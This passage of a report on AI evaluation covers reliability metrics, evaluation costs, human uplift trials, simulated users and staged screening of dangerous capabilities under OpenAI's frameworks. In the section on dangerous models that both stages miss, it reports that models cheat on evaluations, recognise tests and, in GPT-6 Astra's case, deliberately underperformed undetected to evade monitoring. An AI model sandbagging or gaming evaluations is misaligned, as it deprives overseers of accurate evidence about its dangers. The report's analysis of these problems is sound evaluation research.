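where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 runs has a single-run rate of 75 per cent. Its pass^2 is 15/28, or 54 per cent, and its pass@2 is 27/28, or 96 per cent. The formulas assume that every run starts afresh. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this fails if an earlier attempt changes something outside the agent, such as a booking that the evaluator forgot to cancel.

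According to the Hugging Face post, success on τ-bench can fall from 60 per cent on one run to 25 per cent when all eight runs must succeed. If the agent had a 60 per cent chance on every task, it would pass all eight runs less than 2 per cent of the time. The agent must therefore solve some tasks reliably and others only sometimes or never. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes and never solves, which is more informative to a buyer than either percentage.

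The ranking of recent models can change when evaluators consider consistency. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of about 500 business tasks.

| Model | Success on one run | Estimated success on all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 25.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| o3-pro | 19.3% | 1.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol beats GPT-6 Astra on a single run but is less than half as likely to succeed every time, so an evaluator who could afford only one run per task would have recommended the wrong model to a company that needs consistency. The estimates in the last column seem slightly high, because GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 20 runs on 82 tasks, about 16 per cent of the total.

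The right measure depends on the claim. If the health company wants to know how many patients get a good answer, the single-run average is enough. If it claims that the chatbot never recommends a dangerous dose, one failure in 20 runs refutes the claim. pass@k suits a programmer who can try several solutions and reliably test which one works.

### Eight repeats or eight times as many tasks

Running the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000, compared with $40,000 for a single run. *IDA-Bench* (2025), a test of data analysis, repeated its runs for only two models because of the cost. The score of one of them, DeepSeek-V3, fell from 25 per cent on one run to 5 per cent when three runs had to succeed.

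Evaluators who want pass^8 can avoid some of this expense by stopping each task at the first failure, since the agent can then no longer pass all eight runs. For an agent whose success rate falls from 60 per cent on one run to 25 per cent on all eight, this would take between three and just over four runs per task on average. If the leaderboard's agents behaved in the same way, and failed runs cost as much as successful ones, the total cost would be roughly $125,000 to $165,000. But the evaluator would learn less about the tasks that the agent solves only sometimes.

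Adding new tasks usually improves the precision of an average score more than repeating existing ones, because repeats don't reduce the variation between tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and two-thirds of the variance in its results comes from differences between tasks. Repeats can then reduce only the remaining third.

| Design | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one run each | 50 | 6.9 points |
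| 50 tasks, eight runs each | 400 | 5.8 points |
| 400 tasks, one run each | 400 | 2.4 points |

Spending eight times as much on runs barely helps if the evaluator keeps the same 50 tasks. But repeats need no new tasks, while the 400-task design requires someone to write 350 more. Repeats are also much more useful when the question is only how the agent does on those 50 tasks. The choice of tasks then no longer counts as error, so the extra runs reduce the standard error from 4 points to 1.4.

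### Who can afford to check a developer's results

The Hugging Face post argues that cost now determines who can evaluate the leading systems. University groups, government safety institutes and journalists may have the technical skill but not the money, which would leave developers to test their own models. Comparing six models on PaperBench with three runs each would cost more than $150,000.

That figure comes from one of the most expensive benchmarks. Most of the median costs in Ndzomga's table are below $200, so a small group can still check one agent once on many benchmarks. The argument is stronger for repeated runs, expensive models and comparisons across scaffolds, which are the checks that are needed, given the evidence on reliability. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard shows that a university-led project can do this work, although it relied on charitable funding and free access from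 OpenAI, one of the companies it was evaluating. It has since paused tests of new models to concentrate on reliability.

A checker also has to find out why a result differs from the developer's. Epoch AI found that the open model GLM-4.6 scored around 80 per cent on a science test through some companies' servers and below 40 per cent through others. Causes included cut-off answers and wrongly transmitted settings. A checker who gets a low score may need several more runs to find out whether the developer's claim is false or the low score comes from a fault like these.

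Sharing results item by item would avoid some of this duplicated work. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish each item, the model's response, its score and the test conditions. Its demonstration, OpenEval, is an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items. Other researchers can use such records to find faulty items, regrade answers or look for signs of contamination, which they can't do with only a single percentage score.

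The compression methods depend on shared records too. Polo and colleagues needed hundreds of models' answers to fit their formula, and Ndzomga could do his study only because two leaderboards had published results for every task. OpenEval has as few as 11 models for some datasets, which is little data for fitting an item-response model. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses existing scores to predict a model's results on benchmarks it has not been run on. These predictions may help an evaluator decide what to run next, but they cannot reveal an unexpected failure on the benchmarks they replace.

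The main objection to sharing is contamination. Evaluators could publish scores and item numbers while keeping the questions private. That would be enough for compression, but outsiders could not judge the quality of the questions. Someone also has to convert results from many formats. The Hugging Face post promotes Every Eval Ever, a project that provides a common format and conversion tools.

The post claims, without giving a calculation, that using each expensive result twice would save more money than every compression technique combined. This looks too strong, because using each result twice halves the number of runs, which saves about as much as Ndzomga's rule. Reuse does avoid dropping any tasks. But an auditor who reuses a developer's records can only recheck the grading. To find out whether the developer ran the test five times and published the best result, the auditor would have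 to pay for new runs.

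## Testing with people, and with simulated people

Every test so far has given the chatbot prepared inputs. Real patients decide for themselves what to type, and they may misread the reply or ignore it. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot helps patients therefore has to study people using it, but few evaluators do. Caban cites a review of 84 papers, of which 83 per cent measured technical performance and only 30 per cent included any human-centred evaluation.

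### How an uplift study works

An uplift study is an experiment that compares people who use an AI system with people who don't. The health company could recruit several hundred adults, describe an illness to each of them and ask what kind of care they would seek. It would randomly assign each person to use either the chatbot or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Because assignment is random, the two groups should be similar in education, medical knowledge and anything else that affects the answers. The company would decide in advance to measure the share of people who pick the right kind of care, and the uplift is the difference in that share between the groups.

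The meaning of the result depends on what help the comparison group had. If it had none, the chatbot would get credit for information that a search engine also provides. It is also hard to keep that group away from AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines now include AI-written answers, that participants may use a chatbot after hours, and that people in the two groups may talk to each other.

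Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the chatbot. If 43 per cent of people choose correctly without it and 53 per cent with it, the company needs about 390 people in each group. If the chatbot adds only 5 points, it needs about 1,550.

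### Beginners in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. Leading models had raised concern by outperforming experts on written benchmarks of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting.

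The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, to two groups. One group had only the internet, with AI tools blocked, while the other also had the leading models of mid-2025, with their safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each person was in.

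The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

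The interval is wide because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without the models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the formula above, detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent would take about 320 people per group, or somewhat fewer with the one-sided test the trial used.

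After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that someone with language models would be about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as someone without them, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. An analysis chosen afterwards is usually weaker evidence than a planned one, but this one draws on far more information than nine successes, and a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

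The upper end of the interval, a 2.6-fold improvement, matters most for a safety decision. A larger improvement on a typical task is unlikely, at least for beginners using those models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating this as a worst case, because newer models and better tools could help more.

The benchmarks may have measured the models' knowledge accurately. But experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Forty per cent of the people with language models never uploaded an image to the model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

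### Members of the public with a medical problem

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a trial much like the one the health company would need. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions.

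The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group used a search engine or a trusted website. Each person read one or two scenarios, chose a response and named the conditions behind the choice. The researchers also gave the same scenarios and questions directly to the models.

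| How often a relevant condition came up | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer when it worked alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In its conversations with participants | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In participants' final answers | under 35% | under 35% | under 35% |

The models failed to make about a quarter of the correct suggestions because they did not get all the necessary information. In 16 of 30 closely read conversations, the person's first message left some of it out. Even more correct suggestions were lost after the models had made them. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, only about a third of them correct, and participants were poor at telling which ones to keep. Participants without an assigned chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who had one.

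The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right kind of care, and about 43 per cent of all choices were correct. With 600 responses per group, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 8 percentage points, so a smaller benefit or harm is still possible. The models chose correctly only 56.3 per cent of the time on their own, so people had less to gain from using them on this task.

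Bean and colleagues then tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions, but people using it succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. Across the scenarios, exam scores were largely uncorrelated with people's results. That finding is less secure, because some scenarios had very few matching questions. Tinnitus had only six, and a score of 80 per cent on six questions has a standard error of about 16 points. The gap between the models' results alone and with users is stronger evidence, because the scenarios and questions were identical.

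### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR in which sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI tools, mainly a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Each programmer therefore worked both with and without AI, which makes a small sample more informative.

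Some earlier experiments and high scores on coding benchmarks had suggested that AI would save a lot of time. One experiment had found a 56 per cent speedup, but its task was to write a very basic web server that passed tests the programmers could see. In METR's trial, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, while outside experts in economics predicted 39 per cent and those in machine learning 38 per cent.

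Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Afterwards they still believed that AI had cut the time by 20 per cent, so relying on a user survey would have led to the opposite conclusion. The projects' high standards may partly explain the slowdown, since maintainers reject much AI-written code that passes the tests.

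This result left open how newer tools affect programmers' speed. METR (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and covered more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had taken part before, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

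METR considers these estimates unreliable, because more programmers now refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI probably helped most, and METR thinks the true speedup was larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. Participants who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

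As one remedy, METR is considering giving everyone the same fixed tasks. This would stop programmers from holding tasks back, but would also bring back the artificial assignments that the first trial was designed to avoid.

### A review of 28 cases

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, collected 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which good scores did not lead to useful results. They sort most of the failures into three types. In one type, developers measured a convenient substitute for what mattered. For example, an American algorithm used the cost of patients' healthcare to represent their need for it. Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same risk score.

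In other cases, evaluators measured how well people performed with AI help, but not how well they performed later without it. Averages also hid poor results for particular groups. Some systems failed more generally. For example, a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis missed 67 per cent of cases, although it had done well in its developer's own tests.

Mondal and Bhardwaj give no search procedure or rule for including a case. They chose cases as examples of scores and usefulness diverging, so they would have excluded a deployment in which the benchmark was a good guide. The review therefore cannot show how often benchmarks mislead. The paper also gives the number of cases as 28, 25 and 24 in different places. Several cases, including the sepsis tool, involve older predictive software instead of generative AI. Another case is a conjecture, based on memory research, that AI summaries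 may harm learning.

The collection is still useful as a list of things to check. For instance, the health company could ask whether people who rely on its chatbot for a year become worse at recognising an emergency without it. None of the three trials measured that kind of lasting effect.

### Objections to making trials the standard

Trials with people are slow, and their costs vary widely. The pay figures below are estimates based on the reported hours or payments. The estimate for the laboratory trial uses an invented rate of $20 an hour.

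| Trial | People | Data collected | Published | Pay for participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology laboratory | 153 | June to August 2025 | February 2026 | about $450,000 at $20 an hour |
| Medical decisions | 1,298 | August to October 2024 | February 2026 | about £2,900 |
| Programmers, first trial | 16 | February to June 2025 | July 2025 | about $74,000 |

Developers had replaced the models tested in the medical trial long before it was published. New models came out while the laboratory trial was running, and the researchers added them partway through.

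Each trial also covers one kind of person doing one kind of work. Experts worked more slowly on familiar code, but beginners might not. The medical participants imagined an illness from a written description, so they felt none of the fear or pain that might change what a real patient types. The medical trial had 1,298 people but only ten scenarios, all about common conditions, so adding participants would not show how the chatbots handle rare ones.

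The objection about old models applies more to the size of an effect than to its causes. A newer chatbot might ask better questions, but patients will probably still leave out symptoms in their first message. The health company could use the transcripts to write more realistic test items even if the trial's percentages were out of date.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and argues that uplift studies should not aim for statistical power or formal hypothesis tests. After trying a protocol with volunteers, its researchers concluded that a rich description of how AI changes people's behaviour is more valuable. They say that regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer.

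This is reasonable when the budget covers only a dozen people. Watching them can reveal, for example, that users misunderstand a warning. But a company deciding whether to release a chatbot does face a yes-or-no choice, and it cannot learn from a description of a dozen people whether the chatbot makes harmful decisions 5 per cent more common. *STREAM (ChemBio)* more modestly recommends stating clearly what a small study does and does not have the power to show. Researchers have also begun to write guidance for such trials, including *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026).

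### How simulated users work

Evaluators who can't recruit people for every model often have a language model play the user, as in Bloom and τ-bench. They give it a goal, background facts and rules for the role. In the simulated version of the Oxford medical trial, GPT-4o received a scenario and instructions to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday words and invent no symptoms. Software passed messages between this simulated patient and the chatbot until the patient answered the same questions as the human participants. Other developers train a model to write like a user, or give it a persona with a particular age, temperament or level of skill.

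Simulated users never get tired or drop out, and an evaluator can test every new model with the same set of them. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) describes systems in which simulated users try out web pages, including one that detected usability improvements between versions of an interface. For such a comparison, the simulated users need to respond to the difference between the two designs, but their conversations don't have to be very realistic.

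### Comparisons with real users

In the Oxford trial, simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of conversations, compared with under 35 per cent for people using the same chatbots. The simulated patients were also far too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right care or none did, so ten simulations gave little more information than one. The simulated patients' choices of care only weakly predicted people's choices in the same scenario, and their success at naming conditions did not predict people's success. These relationships are uncertain because there were only ten scenarios per model, but the difference in average success is large.

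Two other studies replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used 18 shopping tasks and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The customer-service agent was always GPT-4o. With Americans, it succeeded only 39 per cent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five runs with simulated users, and 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks where it had failed all five.

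Chance may explain part of the second difference. The researchers chose those tasks because all five simulated runs had failed, and an agent with a 30 per cent chance of success on each run would fail all five about one time in six. Chance is less likely to explain the drop from 60 to 39 per cent, but there were only three tasks at each level.

The score also depended on which model simulated the customer. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a developer could gain almost 9 points by switching simulators without improving its agent.

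Simulated users also represented some people better than others. Seshadri and colleagues compared white Americans who spoke Standard American English with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded on 50.6 per cent of the white speakers' tasks and 39.4 per cent of the Black speakers' tasks. The average gap between simulated and human results, measured at each level of difficulty, was 11.7 points for the white speakers and 20.3 for the Black speakers. A company that tested only with simulated users could miss the poorer service that the Black speakers received.

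Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. They scored each measured behaviour by

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is the simulator's rate and H is the human rate. For example, if people were polite in 20 per cent of messages and a simulator in 60 per cent, the similarity would be 50. The researchers combined four types of behaviour with the agent's success rates and the users' ratings of the service into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while one group of people compared with others scored 92.7.

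The simulated customers tended to give all their details at once, show little real uncertainty and change course without objecting when the agent made a mistake. Real customers pushed back more. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulation is an "easy mode" that raises agents' success rates. Simulated users also gave higher ratings, with GPT-5.1 overrating the service by 18 per cent of the scale. More capable models were not reliably more realistic users, and the four models trained for simulation or humanlike behaviour all scored below 68.

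However, simulators came closer to people on some parts of the index than on others. With GPT-4o as the customer, the agent's success rates differed from those with people by about 10 points on average across levels of difficulty, compared with about 8 points between one group of people and others. Some simulators may therefore be adequate for estimating how often an agent completes a customer-service task, even though they write and rate differently from people. Medical advice seems harder to simulate, perhaps because the patient has to work out which symptoms matter and which suggestion to believe. τ-bench's automatic score for task completion was also largely unrelated to how people judged the service.

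In all these comparisons, the humans were acting out instructions about someone else's illness or order, which probably made them behave more like the simulators than real patients and customers would.

Mondal and Bhardwaj want evaluators to calibrate simulators against data from real deployments, and they oppose approving a system on simulated results alone. The health company could do this calibration by running the same scenarios with simulated patients and fewer real people, then correcting the simulated results as it would correct a model grader's. In the Oxford trial, simulated and human results for naming medical conditions were so weakly related that this approach would save almost nothing on that task.

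Simulation may not save much on participants' pay either. The Oxford researchers paid about £1.20 per human conversation, far less than the $15 the health company pays a doctor to grade one answer. Simulation would mainly save time, because collecting the human conversations took nearly eight weeks.

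## Using cheap tests to decide when to run expensive ones

A trial with hundreds of people can take months, so nobody can repeat one for every chatbot update. The health company could instead rerun its 200 questions after each update, for about $70 with a model grader, and pay doctors to study the chatbot only when the score drops. This is staged evaluation, in which evaluators use cheap tests to decide when to run expensive ones. The doctors' work also serves as a check on the cheap test. If they find a serious fault in a version whose score had not changed, the company needs new questions.

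Developers use the same design to look for dangerous abilities, except that a high score is then the warning.

### Screening 20 models

In an example with invented numbers, a developer produces 20 models, 4 of which could give real help to someone making a weapon. An automated test flags 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 30 per cent of the others. Experts then study every flagged model and always judge correctly whether it is dangerous.

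On average, the test flags 3.6 of the 4 dangerous models and 4.8 of the 16 others. Experts therefore study about 8 models instead of 20, but the test misses an average of 0.4 dangerous models. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing at least one dangerous model is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent.

The developer can move the cut-off, the score at which the test flags a model. The table assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, and that an automated test costs $5,000 per model and an expert study costs $200,000.

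| Dangerous models flagged | Other models flagged | Expert studies | Dangerous models missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 2.6 | 2.0 | $0.6 million |
| 80% | 17% | 5.9 | 0.8 | $1.3 million |
| 90% | 30% | 8.4 | 0.4 | $1.8 million |
| 95% | 44% | 10.8 | 0.2 | $2.3 million |
| 99% | 70% | 15.2 | 0.04 | $3.1 million |
| No automated test | | 20 | 0 | $4.0 million |

Each additional dangerous model costs more to catch. Raising the share caught from 80 to 90 per cent costs about $1.2 million per extra dangerous model, and raising it from 95 to 99 per cent costs about $5.4 million. Dropping the automated test and studying every model would cost about $22 million per extra dangerous model caught.

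The right cut-off depends on how much harm a missed model could do. If a missed model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected loss would be $10 million, and the 99 per cent row would be the best choice. But experts' time may be scarcer than money. A developer whose experts can complete only six studies has to accept something like the 80 per cent row, however much harm a missed model could do.

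### How OpenAI combines automated tests and expert studies

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out a staged design for three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines two danger levels for each, High and Critical. A model reaches the High level for biological and chemical ability, for example, if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development.

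OpenAI calls its automated tests "scalable evaluations". Before running one, it sets an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached a danger level. It tries to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so it tests a version that rarely refuses requests, with the highest settings and the best scaffold available. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better scaffold.

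The expensive stage consists of "deep dives", which can include red teaming by experts, consultations, laboratory studies and tests by outside organisations. OpenAI intends these to confirm or correct the results of the automated tests.

OpenAI does not put every version of a model through the process. It tests every frontier model it plans to release, agents substantially more capable than earlier ones (even if only its own staff will use them), and existing models whose conditions of use change significantly. A smaller model derived from one below the High level usually needs no extra safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to expect a large gain in ability.

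The test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model is not dangerous and stop there. It can also decide that the model has reached a danger level, or ask for a deep dive if it needs more evidence. A high score does not automatically lead to expert work. The group also considers how sound the tests are. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

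This flexibility is useful when a test turns out to be faulty. It also means outsiders can't tell from a published score whether OpenAI should have called in experts.

OpenAI says it wants its tests to have high recall and precision. In the screening example, recall is the share of dangerous models that the test flags (90 per cent), and precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous (43 per cent). Moving the cut-off raises one but lowers the other, so only a better test can improve both.

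OpenAI first used version 2 for its models o3 and o4-mini, and the advisory group found that neither reached the High level in any of the three areas. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), written to meet Californian and European rules, keeps the combination of automated tests and expert evidence. It adds "light touch" tests, which OpenAI may run when it updates a model or suspects that the risk has changed. It does not replace the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI still describes as the foundation of its approach. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework* to cover training as well as release more fully.

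### Asking experts to try their own scenarios

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes structured probing, one form of expert work the company uses. OpenAI invited a panel of biologists and other specialists to examine ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They tried complete scenarios of their own on a version of the model that answers any request, including harmful ones. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice, and noted the steps at which its guidance was specific enough to be useful.

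OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming, which it uses to attack particular safeguards. The surveys make the experts' judgements easier to compare than free-form notes would.

The scores for novices are weaker evidence because no novices took part, so experts had to imagine what a beginner would ask and misunderstand. Such predictions can be badly wrong, as outside experts' forecasts were in METR's first trial with programmers. An uplift study measures the effect on novices directly but takes much longer than a panel.

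Experts can also review a developer's methods instead of repeating its tests. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained the model to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few outside groups have the equipment to do this, so OpenAI shared its results and methods with outside assessors over several weeks and changed the final procedure in response to their comments. Such a review costs far less than a second experiment, but the reviewers depend on the developer for the data.

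### What government institutes and other developers do

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators. The guide recommends much the same combination as OpenAI's framework, describing automated tests as particularly valuable for screening "alongside periodic human review".

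The guide is more cautious about what the automated tests measure. Automation favours abilities that a machine can easily score, so the network wants evaluators to justify automatic grading separately and to check the grades against human ones. The guide leaves open whether versions of a test that use less computing power are good practice.

The UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, one of the software packages the guide suggests for running public benchmarks. A government institute can use the same staged design as a developer, but its results have a different effect. OpenAI's advisory group can recommend safeguards to the people who control the release, while government institutes and private testers in the US and UK usually depend on developers to give them access voluntarily.

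Other developers have similar policies. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, such policies typically specify when and how often developers test their models, for example before release, during training and afterwards. OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Anthropic has also acted on inconclusive tests, releasing Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

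### Dangerous models that both stages miss

Staging saves money, but it can't catch more of the dangerous models than sending every model to the same experts would. If the experts recognise only 90 per cent of the dangerous models they study, and their mistakes are unrelated to those of the automated test, the two stages together catch 81 per cent, or about 3.2 of the 4 dangerous models in the example.

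Mistakes shared by both stages are harder to deal with. Suppose one of the four models can recognise a test and hides its ability. Lowering the cut-off would send this model to the experts, but it might hide the ability from them too. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and learn to recognise them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

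The *Preparedness Framework* proposes two responses to a model that underperforms on purpose. OpenAI can find a testing method that overcomes the behaviour, or it can assume a cautious upper limit for what the model would have scored. An upper limit doesn't require anyone to catch the model hiding its ability, but it has to be high to be safe, and a high limit will flag more harmless models.

Evaluators can also cause a shared mistake. If the automated tests and the experts use the same poor scaffold, both will underestimate the model. Outside groups with their own methods make this less likely. For GPT-5, OpenAI let several organisations run their own tests, and some could read the model's reasoning. However, these groups sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish.

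The developer also has to find out how many dangerous models its automated test misses. Experts who study only flagged models can count false alarms but not misses. They would also have to study some unflagged models, preferably chosen at random, just as doctors have to grade a random sample of answers to correct a model grader.

There may be too few models to measure the miss rate well. In the screening example, the 12 or so unflagged models include on average 0.4 dangerous ones, so studying two at random would find a dangerous one only 7 per cent of the time. Even if experts studied all 20 models and found that the test had flagged all four dangerous ones, the test's true detection rate could still be as low as 47 per cent (the lower limit of a one-sided 95 per cent interval).

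OpenAI says it will do periodic deep dives to validate its automated tests, but version 2 sets no schedule for them and doesn't require them for low-scoring models. With so few models, such checks are better for finding what the tests leave out than for estimating a miss rate. An expert might notice, for example, that a model gives excellent help from photographs while every test question uses text.

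### When every leading model is flagged

Staging works only while the automated test clears some models. If c is the price of the automated test, e the price of an expert study and f the share of models flagged, then

average cost per model = c + f × e.

This is less than e only if f is below 1 − c/e. At the prices in the screening example, staging saves money as long as the test flags fewer than 97.5 per cent of models. If it flags all 20, the developer pays $4.1 million, $100,000 more than without the test.

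Models can cross a test's cut-off quickly. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that the success rate rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November. With a cut-off of 50 per cent, the best model available in August would have been cleared, and the best one three months later would have been flagged.

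The loss of evidence is worse than the wasted money. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI explains that some tests can help rule out a danger level but can't establish that a model has reached it. A model that can't answer written questions about laboratory work probably can't guide a beginner through it, so a low score is reassuring. But the laboratory trial with novices suggested that a high score may not mean the model would help a beginner in practice. When every leading model scores high, the developer can't tell from the cheap test whether any of them has reached the danger level.

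One response is precautionary classification, in which the developer treats a model as dangerous without having shown that it is. OpenAI did this for biology with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In the screening example, putting safeguards on every flagged model would guard against the same 3.6 dangerous models as the expert studies do, but would also restrict 4.8 harmless ones.

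Adding safeguards as a precaution makes sense when they are cheap compared with expert work. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next, so the cost per model should fall. However, the safeguards sometimes block users' legitimate work.

Precaution is much more expensive at the Critical level, where version 2 requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company came close to this with Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) announced that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

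OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests behind the final decision. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built another version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, a component of web browsers. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

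Both benchmarks start from known flaws, but the Critical level requires a model to find unknown ones in many well-protected systems. Experts therefore tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, 25 days after the warning.

In this case the expert stage supplied evidence that the automated tests could not. The new V8 benchmark helped with contamination, but its 20 items could detect only large differences, and a harder set of known flaws would still not have tested the right ability. The published expert results describe attacks on only one browser and one operating system, and OpenAI had to judge whether these justified a claim about "many" systems.

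OpenAI has since suggested a much cheaper basis for deciding when a model needs more scrutiny. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, an essay by the company in November 2026 proposed perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for capability thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln P),

where P is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

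Perplexity takes little computation, so a developer can measure it for every version of a model. Models are also unlikely to reach a perfect score, since nobody can predict text with certainty. But perplexity provides little information about any particular danger. Better tools or extra training in hacking could make a model more dangerous without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Comparisons between companies would also require using the same texts and adjusting for differences in how models divide words into tokens. Perplexity could help a developer decide when to start a full set of tests, but using it to skip those tests would first require evidence that it is connected to the dangers they test for.

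### Frequent releases and short testing windows

Developers defend automated tests mainly by citing the speed of releases. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) argues that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests have to keep up. Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI said that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

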